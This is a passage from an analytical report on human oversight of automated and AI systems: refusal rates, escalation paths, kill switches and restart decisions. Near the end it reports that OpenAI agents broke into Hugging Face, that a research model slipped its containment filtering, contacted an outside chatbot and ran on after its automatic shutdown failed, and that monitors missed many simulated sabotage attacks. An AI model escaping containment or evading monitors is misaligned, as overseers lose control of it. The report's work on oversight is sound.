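The 0.58% refusal rate alone doesn't prove that the Polish clerks were rubber-stamping, because we would also need to know how often the system was wrong. At that rate, operators of an AI system that handles 10,000 cases would refuse 58 of its outputs. If the system errs in 2% of cases, it makes 200 errors, of which the operators catch at most 58, or 29%, and miss at least 142. If it errs in only 0.3% of cases, it makes 30 errors, and the 58 refusals could include all of them, along with 28 unnecessary refusals.

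In general, if e is the error rate, h the share of errors that operators refuse and f the share of correct outputs that they refuse, the refusal rate is

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f.

An organisation that counts its refusals knows only r, and it can't work out h, the figure it needs, without also knowing e and f. When the refusal rate is lower than the error rate, operators can be catching at most r/e of the errors, which is a useful warning that some are getting through. But the count doesn't show that operators caught any errors, because all 58 refusals could have been of correct outputs.

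A high refusal rate can also mislead, because people can refuse many more requests than are dangerous and still approve most of the dangerous ones. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of permission requests, or 300 in every 10,000. Suppose ten of those 10,000 requests are dangerous (an invented figure) and users refuse dangerous requests as often as the testers did. They would refuse one or two of the ten and approve the rest, and nearly all of the 300 rejections would be for other reasons.

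The number of refusals also depends on whether people had a chance to refuse. In *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a student project, 160 people registered for exams on a prototype website. Users intervened fewer times and made fewer errors when the system suggested choices or made them for the user. Qasemzadeh notes that few interventions may mean that the output needed little correction or that users had little opportunity to correct it.

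To judge refusals, an organisation first has to find out how often the system is wrong. It could plant errors, or have a random sample of the outputs that operators accepted checked independently. Suppose reviewers find that 40 of the 58 refusals were justified. They then check 1,000 of the 9,942 accepted outputs and find 16 errors, which suggests about 159 errors in all the accepted outputs. Operators would then have caught 40 of roughly 199 errors, or 20%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 30%, but even 30% would be a reason to act.

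Checking takes more work as the system gets better. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%, reviewers would have to check about 1,000 randomly chosen cases and find no errors. They also need a way to recognise an error, which is easy when a command deletes a database but harder when a tool profiles an unemployed person, because nobody can look up the correct profile. Polish officials could have had two experienced clerks interview a sample of people for an hour each, without seeing the tool's result, and counted how often both clerks disagreed with it. Cases where the clerks disagreed with each other would also have told officials something about the tool, because those people may not have had a single correct profile.

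## Passing a case or alarm to someone who can act

An operator who refuses an output can't always settle the case alone. If a fraud-detection system freezes the wrong bank account, a clerk may need a manager to release it. An escalation has five parts. The *trigger* is the event that should start it, such as the customer's complaint. The *sender* is the person or system that passes the case on, and the *channel* is the phone line, button or queue that carries it. The *receiver* is the person with the authority or skill to deal with the case, and the *response* is what the receiver does.

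An escalation usually needs two people who know what to do, while a refusal needs only one. The clerk may not know which cases the manager wants to see, or how to reach the manager in the evening. The manager may be getting the first such call in years and not know how to release an account. The manager may also misread the message, as Fukushima's emergency centre did when the shift supervisor reported little steam. Suppose the clerk gets the case to the manager 70% of the time, and the manager then handles it correctly 70% of the time. Then 49% of cases are handled correctly, and training the clerks alone can't raise that above 70%.

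### Calling for help on a hospital ward

The best measurements come from hospitals and don't involve AI. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, which brings critical-care staff to a general ward when a patient is getting worse. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* explains that researchers divide this system into an "afferent limb", in which ward staff notice the deterioration and call the team, and an "efferent limb", the team's response. The afferent limb covers the trigger, sender and channel, and the efferent limb covers the receiver and response.

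MERIT, the first large randomised trial of these teams, assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and the other 11 to carry on as usual (MERIT study investigators, 2005, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*). According to *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006), after two months of baseline measurements, staff in the 12 hospitals had four months of lectures, videos and booklets on when and how to call. The calling criteria were on posters and attached to every ID badge. The teams then ran for six months, during which each hospital was responsible for keeping its staff aware of them.

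Staff in the 12 hospitals called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the main outcome, which combined cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths, hardly differed (5.31 and 5.86 per 1,000 admissions, p = 0.64). Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care.

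That figure leaves out patients who met the criteria but never reached intensive care, including any whom the team treated successfully on the ward, so the overall calling rate may have been higher or lower. Still, it shows how much missed calls can limit what a good team achieves. Suppose staff call for 30% of the patients who are heading for one of the three outcomes, and the team saves half of those. The total then falls by 15%, which is half the reduction the trial was designed to detect. Chrysochoou and Gunn think the trial most likely found no effect because it was too small, since it would have needed more than 100 hospitals, but they also point to the missed calls.

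The ward staff had little chance to get used to calling the team. At the MERIT rate, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, the minimum for the trial, would make about 174 calls a year. The team would get decent practice from more than three calls a week. But if the hospital had 500 nurses (an invented figure), the average nurse would call about once every three years.

Longer preparation may help. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared for 12 months, compared with four in MERIT, and had 5.6 times as many calls per patient. But the patients studied were all recovering from major surgery, so they may have needed the team more often. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* covers twelve hospitals over ten years. Death rates were about 12% lower in periods with a team, after adjustment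 for the year. The odds of death fell in a team's first two years and fell further after that. This is consistent with staff gradually learning to use the teams, although other improvements in care could also produce the same pattern.

### Why nurses hesitate

Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses at a Canadian teaching hospital that displays its calling criteria. The nurses could name the criteria, but some had been taught about the team only once, at induction, or not at all. "I'm not really sure I ever learned why to call," one said. Most of what they knew came from watching colleagues, who might have been doing it wrong.

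The nurses also didn't know whether to ring the team's portable phone or the switchboard, or how to ask a question without starting a full emergency response. One nurse wanted only to consult the team, but the switchboard operator insisted on announcing an emergency over the loudspeakers. Some nurses had been told off for calling the wrong team.

Better instructions would not have removed all the nurses' reasons for waiting. They feared looking incompetent if the patient turned out to be fine, and they didn't want to disturb a team that might be busy. Calling was especially hard when the patient's own doctors said they had things under control. Nurses who had made several calls found it easier, particularly if the team had told them they were right to call. Someone who rarely calls therefore gets less reassurance as well as less practice.

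The interviews covered six volunteers from one hospital, so they can't show how common these problems are. Some of the volunteers knew that the interviewer worked on the response team. That might have made them politer about the team, so the complaints they did make are more believable.

### When nobody comes

A correct call can still go unanswered. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* describes a Nigerian teaching hospital where staff called a new rapid response team 95 times in seven months. Nobody came to 11 of those calls, and all four members never came to the same one. Those who missed calls said they were busy with other patients.

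It is probably common for members of rapid response teams to have other duties. *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?*, a 2025 review, covered 23 studies. Only seven reported whether team members had other duties, and in six of those they did. Organisations that name a busy manager as the escalation contact for an AI system are taking the same risk, which won't show on a contact list.

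### Customer-service chats handed to people

In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI agent built on a large language model in customer service for its online marketplace Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the experiment. The agent handled only standardised problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. The company randomly chose 302 of the 647 workers in the experiment to supervise the agent alongside their other chats, while the rest answered every customer themselves.

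Two algorithms monitored each of the agent's chats. One checked for signs of frustration, and the other for requests the agent couldn't handle. When either found a problem, the system passed the chat to the supervising worker, who had to finish it. Workers could also take over on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start. The table shows the differences.

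| What started the escalation | Chats | Length of chat | Customers who returned with the same problem within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, technical problem | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm, frustrated customer | 954 | +50% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | 1,362 | +10% | −3 percentage points (borderline) | −0.52 |
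| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues give the changes in length as 19%, 41%, 10% and −65%, because they read logarithmic estimates directly as percentages. The table converts them.)

The workers made up for the agent's technical failures, though it took them longer. They did much worse with frustrated customers, and Wang and colleagues offer two connected reasons. The algorithm usually raised the alarm late in the chat, when the customer was already angry. The workers then made less effort, perhaps because they thought the chat was beyond saving. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. They also did less to seek information or propose solutions, but showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

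The drop in effort is real but fairly small. Workers also contributed a smaller share of the conversation in these chats (43% against 65%), partly because the agent had already been talking for longer when they arrived. The comparison probably also exaggerates how badly the workers did. Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began, including the tone of the customer's first message. But the algorithm then selected the agent's chats in which the customer had become frustrated, while many customers in the matched human chats stayed calm. Frustrated customers would probably have given lower ratings whoever had served them.

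When workers took over on their own initiative, they did so earlier and the results were better, though they may have picked chats that were easier to save. They had little financial reason to make the extra effort, because pay for these chats depended on the number completed, whether the agent or the worker did the work.

The experiment shows that a receiver can be present, trained and quick to reply, and still get the case too late. It provides no evidence about lost familiarity, because nobody had supervised the agent for more than 17 days and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well workers knew the takeover procedure.

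### Operators who never took over

*Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) describes a much simpler AI system, an animated character that listens to people talk about, say, a holiday and gives short, sympathetic replies. A remote operator watches by video, has to decide whether to step in, and can speak through the character after clicking a microphone button.

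In pilot sessions, Kawai and colleagues told operators to take over whenever the conversation seemed to be breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, although the button for taking over was not difficult to use. The researchers suggest that the operators hadn't had time to get used to the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or couldn't tell when to step in, but they did not test these explanations.

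The researchers then added on-screen prompts that gave a reason for taking over, such as four seconds of silence or three stock replies in a row. In the main experiment, the operator took over in 16 of 20 sessions, a median of 4.5 times in eight minutes. Users rated the character higher for empathy and interest than users of a fully automatic version did, but not clearly higher for naturalness or timing.

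The prompts probably helped, but we can't tell how much. One operator ran all 20 sessions, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to take over when prompted. The hesitant operators from the pilot might have ignored the prompts as well.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests spiked and some cars had to wait for a reply, which added to the congestion.

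In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to far exceed their normal volume at about 5 p.m., and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were due to ordinary traffic, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars.

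The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says that emergency dispatchers called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

The confirmation requests failed because remote workers were overloaded, not because they were out of practice. They answer these requests routinely and usually promptly, and Waymo says the system had coped with smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution during early deployment and had not adapted them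 to its current scale.

A little arithmetic shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, waits are short. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. If practice makes the workers 10% faster, the backlog still grows by more than five a minute. Cutting requests by a fifth stops it growing. (These figures are invented.)

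An organisation can send a single request on a quiet day to find out whether an escalation path is overloaded or people have forgotten how to use it. If people have forgotten, the request will fail even then, and they need practice. If the path is merely overloaded, it will handle the request well, and the remedy is more staff or fewer requests. Waymo reduced the number of requests from its cars by marking blacked-out areas, and added an alert for sudden surges in requests.

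The hotline is harder to classify. It had already failed in June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. After the power cut, Waymo gave hotline staff more training and a system for prioritising problems, according to SFCTA, so inexperience may have played a part.

### Letting the AI decide when to escalate

An AI system that starts the escalation itself removes several of the nurses' difficulties, such as the fear of looking foolish and having to remember which number to ring. In the Alibaba experiment, the algorithms started 81% of the escalations. If people rarely call for help, an automatic trigger is probably the most effective single improvement.

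However, this works only for problems the system can detect. Taobao's customers rated the chats that nobody escalated 0.86 points lower than similar chats handled by humans, almost as large a drop as for the frustrated customers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's style, since these customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. But some of them may have been unhappy in ways the algorithm missed. A fault in an AI system can also disable the part that should detect it. People therefore still have to pass on the cases the system misses, and they will get less practice at this if it handles all the usual ones.

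Lowering the threshold makes the system send requests for help earlier but also more often. In the example above, an increase from 35 to 50 requests a minute overwhelmed the staff. Automatic triggers can also all fire at once when one cause, such as a power cut, affects every car in the area.

Passing a case promptly to a person may not prevent an error if that person answers wrongly. In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and its system sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash, and the agency has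 not said why the worker made the mistake. The trigger, sender and channel all worked, but it would have been safer for the car to stay stopped.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well practised such workers are. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, and that they answer requests but do not monitor the cars continuously. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote workers step in.

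Having fewer receivers would give each one more practice. Suppose 200 operators each escalate one case every two years, for a total of 100 cases a year. Fifty local supervisors would each receive two a year, while members of a central team of five would each receive 20. But the central team would know less about local conditions, and a surge in cases anywhere would affect all its members. Wang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in customer service. Workers who only supervised the AI might step in sooner, but they would spend their days with customers it had already annoyed and might gradually lose the skills needed to help them.

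## Stopping the whole system, by hand or automatically

Refusing an output or escalating a case leaves the system running. When a fault affects thousands of transactions a minute, somebody has to stop the whole system. That took about 45 minutes at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. The program that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, which was ordinary automation and not AI, made over four million trades in response to 212 small customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

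### What Knight's staff saw and did

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, traces the fault to Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the program. Power Peg originally had a counter that automatically stopped it from sending more orders once a customer had all the shares they wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter.

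From 8.01 that morning until the market opened at 9.30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the trading program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, so anyone looking at it had to know the limit already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

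The technology team looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. This made things worse because the trouble came from the one server that had missed the change, though undoing the latest change is a reasonable first response to most software faults.

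Staff didn't need to understand the fault to disconnect the program from the market. But Knight had no procedures to guide them in an incident, and the SEC concluded that the technology team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the program would have been expensive, since it handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares. Suppose that an unnecessary disconnection would have cost $2 million, an invented figure. If a real fault loses $10 million a minute, ten minutes of diagnosis costs $100 million, so disconnecting first is better whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2%. Staff couldn't have known the rate of loss at the time, which is a good reason to set such a rule in advance.

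Knight reviewed its controls regularly, but staff disagreed about whether some reviews required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Choosing where to stop an AI system

Knight's staff had one program to disconnect, but an organisation that uses AI may have many possible places to intervene, some of which belong to other companies. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from the research centre CSET at Georgetown University, describes several *intervention levels*, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software through which it acts. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. An owner may be neither the AI's developer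 nor the company that uses it.

Suppose a bank processes loans with an agent built on a rented model, and the AI company that supplies the model rents its computers from a cloud provider. The table applies the idea to this example and lists the most likely owners, though contracts can divide control differently.

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | End one agent's run | Turn the agent off in every branch | The bank |
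| Access to the model | Cancel the bank's access | Withdraw the model from all customers | The AI company |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | The bank's network team or an internet provider |
| Computers | Disconnect one chip | Shut down a data centre | The cloud provider |

Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions an incident team may have to answer: where the incident is coming from, which intervention or combination of interventions would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. The answers vary with the incident. Blocking an address or withdrawing access may be enough against a criminal misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped from a test without its developer's knowledge may require several broader stops and more people to coordinate them.

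In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, who prefers to think of a kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" and believes it is hopeless without policies set in advance. Even one product can offer several stops. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

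Each extra stop gives the team another chance to choose wrongly. Suppose only one of the eight stops in the table will work, and the team needs ten minutes to discover that a stop has failed. If it tries them in random order, it will on average make 3.5 wrong attempts and lose 35 minutes. A team that has dealt with a similar incident may choose correctly the first time. This example exaggerates the difference between the two teams, because a broad stop often also stops what a narrower one would, and no team would choose entirely at random. But it leaves out the harm that a wrong attempt can do, as when Knight removed the good code.

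Narrow stops are still worth having because people hesitate to use a stop that seems too drastic. An organisation can get much of the benefit of both narrow and broad stops by making one broad stop the default and ensuring that everyone on duty can use it. Once the system is off, specialists can work out which parts are safe to restore.

### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI did roughly this after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then restored a limited, more secure way of running code and checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models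 intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that time.

According to the same post, OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At Knight, by contrast, the program kept running while staff looked for the cause.

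On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. If this alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed.

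The cause of the delay is unclear. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked and so failed to confirm its effect, which is the last of the six steps of an interruption. Or they may have known that the run was continuing but not known how to stop it or whether they were allowed to. This is a rare case in which an AI system's automatic stop failed and the outcome then depended on people.

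OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company has also built a central system for halting research models, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system connects to every workload in which a research model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

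The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the model. Under the August targets, the monitoring system may take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and the teams may take another 30 to decide, so the halt adds only about 1% to that hour. A fast, reliable halt is still an improvement, because in September the automatic stop failed altogether. If Control Room had worked that day and the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a halt immediately, the run would have stopped within about 19 minutes of the incident instead of nearly three hours.

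The August post names the teams that receive the page, but not which of their members can give the order, what training they get or how often they practise. The security testing it describes uses AI models to attack the boundaries of the research environment, so it tests the containment and not the people on call. OpenAI's staff did have to stop important work several times between July and September, which gave them far more practice recently than staff at most organisations have had. How useful that practice will be in two years depends on who is still there and whether newcomers get any.

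### Whether automatic stops make practice unnecessary

If a machine can detect a dangerous fault and stop the system without help, operators may not need to know how to stop it themselves. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Knight's losses are a good argument for automatic shutdown. Its unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, fast enough to pass a $2 million limit in about a second. An automatic link between the limit and the trading program could have stopped the trading almost immediately, faster than even well-trained people could have acted.

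Other industries have long relied on automatic stops. Refineries and chemical plants have *safety instrumented systems*, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. These systems typically have their own sensors, controller and valves, separate from the equipment that normally runs the plant. If a faulty gauge causes the normal controls to keep heating a tank when the pressure is too high, the safety system can measure the true pressure with its own gauge and cut off the fuel with its own valve, even if no operator has noticed a problem. The separation is essential because a faulty gauge shared by both systems would mislead both.

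Stock markets also halt trading automatically when prices fall very quickly. The halt gives people time to find out what is happening before trading resumes, though it doesn't correct whatever caused the fall. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, compares these halts with the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors and recommends similar *circuit breakers* for AI. They would suit accidents such as a group of AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher considers them less suitable for an AI that is deliberately resisting control, because it can adapt to the response, and instead recommends a series of increasingly severe measures that people authorise one at a time.

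How much human practice still matters depends on how many dangerous events the automatic stop can recognise. Let c be the share it recognises, a the chance that it works when it does, and h the chance that people stop an event the machine has missed. The share of dangerous events that nobody and nothing stops is

(1 − c·a)(1 − h).

The table uses invented figures. In it, the automatic stop works 99% of the time when it detects an event, and practised staff stop 80% of the events it misses, while unpractised staff stop 20%.

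| Share of dangerous events the automatic stop recognises | Unstopped with practised staff | Unstopped with unpractised staff |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |

In the top row, it might be reasonable to spend money on better sensors instead of training. That row could describe a boiler, which has a few well-understood ways of exploding. In the bottom row, lack of practice leaves an extra 30% of dangerous events unstopped. The real difference may be smaller, because an event that confuses the automatic stop may also confuse experienced people.

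Current AI systems seem to be nearer the bottom row, at least for deliberate sabotage. For its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each, according to Axios. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20, so it must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each. On average, a single run would therefore have caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks. An automatic stop connected to that monitoring would have left most of them to people. Anthropic has released newer models since, and ordinary faults may be easier to detect than sabotage.

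### Why automatic stops still need people

Engineers can only build triggers for dangers they have thought of. Knight had several automatic controls, including a cap on how far an order's price could be from the current market price. The cap didn't apply to the 212 orders, which customers had sent before the market opened. Knight also had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, but only in one trading group and only when their profit or loss passed a set limit. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a live system. It responded by changing that system and adding an item to a checklist, without asking whether other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only a repeat of the same problem.

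A stop can also break long before anyone needs it. Power Peg's counter was an automatic stop, and Knight accidentally disabled it seven years before the function ran again. Regular tests limit this risk. Suppose a hidden fault disables an automatic stop once every 50 years on average. The formula used earlier for outdated instructions implies that the stop will be broken about 1% of the time if engineers test it every year, and about 9% if they test it every ten years. Automatic stops still require practice, but some of it moves from operators to the people who test and repair the stop.

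People sometimes bypass automatic stops, as the Therac-25 operators did by pressing P and some lorry drivers did by switching off their brake assistants. Neither case involved modern AI, but operators of an AI system that often stops for no good reason would have the same motive.

Safer designs can make this worse. Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should *fail safe*, disconnecting the system if the breaker itself fails. OpenAI's halt system works this way, and Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could do so too. Each chip would receive a message every minute and stop working if one didn't arrive. If one message in a million got lost, a chip would stop about every ten minutes in a data centre where 100,000 chips each waited for their own message. If they all waited for one shared message, the whole data centre would stop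 about once every two years. Managers would soon want a way to override the mechanism, and staff would learn to use the override much better than the stop. A design that stopped chips only after several missed messages would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to stop a real threat.

### Deciding when to restart

After an automatic stop, somebody has to decide when to restart the system, which usually takes more knowledge than stopping it. If Knight had disconnected its program at the first sign of trouble, removed the new code, and reconnected it, all eight servers would have run Power Peg, and Knight might have lost money even faster.

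Gruetzemacher warns that lifting a shutdown before removing the threat leaves everyone facing the same threat again, and recommends restarting in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis. Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* argues that a system is not recovered until somebody has validated its behaviour. Until then, a manual process or a tested substitute has to carry on the work. After the September incident, OpenAI decided that before any restart it would have to validate its fixes and do more adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to break the safeguards. It planned a fresh training run instead of resuming training of the model that had got online.

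Frequent false alarms make careful checks harder to sustain. Suppose a system stops automatically once a week, one stop in 20 signals a real fault, and the check before each restart finds 70% of the real faults. About one restart in 64, or roughly one every fifteen months, will then put a faulty system back into service. If staff get tired of finding nothing and skip the check, this will happen about every five months. Skipping the check will still seem harmless to them nearly every time.

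Companies also face commercial pressure to restart a system, or never to stop it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is probably technically trivial, but that the incentives are against using it because a shutdown hurts a company's operations and competitive position. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, its rival Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but a manager who keeps a system off can see the losses every day, while the danger of restarting it is only a possibility. It would help to set the restart conditions before an incident and to let someone who isn't responsible for the system's revenue decide whether the system meets them.

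### When nobody can do the work without the AI

An organisation can also reach a point where it shouldn't use a working off switch, because it has no other way to do the work. Suppose an insurer once had 500 clerks who processed 10,000 claims a day, but now uses an AI system and has only 50 clerks. A fault then makes the system wrongly reject 300 claims a day. If the insurer still had 500 clerks, turning the system off would cause little delay, so it should do so at once. With 50, it could process only 1,000 claims a day, and each day of the shutdown would delay another 9,000. Turning the system off would then make sense only if a wrong rejection were at least 30 times as bad as a delay.

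Operators who know where the switch is and practised using it last week may still be right to leave the system running, because a change in staffing has made a once sensible shutdown reckless. More practice with the switch won't change that. Losing skill has the same effect as losing staff, as in the earlier example of the colonoscopy clinic with a faulty tool. To make a shutdown sensible again, the insurer would have to keep enough trained clerks or be able to get them quickly.

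Gruetzemacher lists this kind of dependence as one way people could lose control of AI by accident. People might depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or can no longer decide together to turn it off. No single decision has to cause this. Each time the insurer doesn't replace a clerk who leaves, it saves a salary but makes the next shutdown slightly harder.

Organisations may not discover how much they depend on an AI system until they need to stop using it. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay about the risk of systems that people could not run without AI for more than 72 hours, distinguishes real fallbacks from fake ones. With a real fallback, people know who can turn off the AI and have practised working without it while their leaders watched. With a fake one, planners assume in a document that people will "just switch to manual".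 McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that customers of AI companies also need a plan, because a shutdown could disrupt their daily work. They may not control the timing, because the supplier, or perhaps one day a government, could order the shutdown.

NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* advises businesses to use AI in critical processes only where a shutdown could not have serious adverse consequences. This would preserve the option of stopping, but an organisation that followed the advice strictly would give up AI where it might be most valuable. It would give up less by keeping a second AI system as a fallback. An older model from a different supplier might handle most of the insurer's claims adequately, and the 50 clerks could deal with the rest. This works if the two systems don't share the fault and whoever orders the shutdown doesn't stop both.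 The insurer would have to run the older model regularly to check that it still worked.

### Whether people lose the ability to keep a system off

Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, proposes that shutdown also depends on people's ability to keep a system off after stopping it, which Kim calls *reactivation resistance*. Kim argues that regular use of AI wears this ability down. The main example is the early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the military's use of Anthropic's models. Within nine days, the company refused the Pentagon's demand, the president imposed a ban, and the military ordered a change of systems. Kim describes these as three shutdown mechanisms, none of which kept AI off, because the military changed providers and continued to use it.

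But nobody in this account ordered the military to stop using AI. A company that refuses its customer's terms is ending or limiting a deal, and a ban on one supplier achieves its purpose when the customer moves to another. The dispute shows how easily a large organisation can replace one AI system with another, which matters to anyone who hopes a single company's refusal will stop a particular use of AI. It is not evidence of whether the people involved had lost the ability to manage without AI.

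Kim's other evidence comes from two studies of emotional closeness to AI. Kim interprets the first, a cross-sectional study of 301 American adults, as showing that people use AI for practical purposes first and grow close to it afterwards. But the study observed people at only one point in time, so it is weak evidence about what came first. The second followed 234 university students in Singapore over time and found that habitual use predicted deeper attachment, which is better evidence that attachment grows with use. But neither study looked at operators or asked anyone to keep a system off, and a student who feels close to a chatbot is in a very different position from a clerk whose employer has suspended a claims system.

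Dependence and competition can explain most of the pressure to restart an AI system, even if nobody is emotionally attached to it. The 50 clerks facing 9,000 delayed claims a day would want the AI back even if they hated it. To separate the explanations, researchers could suspend an AI system in two teams with equally good fallbacks, where one team has used the system for years and the other for weeks. If the first team asked for it back sooner, even though its work was going just as well, Kim's idea would have some support.

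OpenAI's experience is slight evidence against the idea. Its staff presumably use AI more than almost anyone, yet the company paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and decided in September not to resume training the model that had got online. But those decisions mainly delayed research, whereas a hospital or insurer that turned off the AI it depended on would have patients or customers waiting from the first day.

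## Drills, seeded errors and other ways to keep a path usable

An organisation that still has a fallback can try to keep its people able to stop the system. Most of the losses described so far come from lack of practice, and organisations can give people practice in several ways. Researchers have run trials of short refreshers and planted errors, but not for shutting down AI systems. Support for bigger exercises, such as deliberately breaking a live system or running a plant without its AI for three days, comes mainly from argument and from the experience of the people who run them.

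### A few minutes every month

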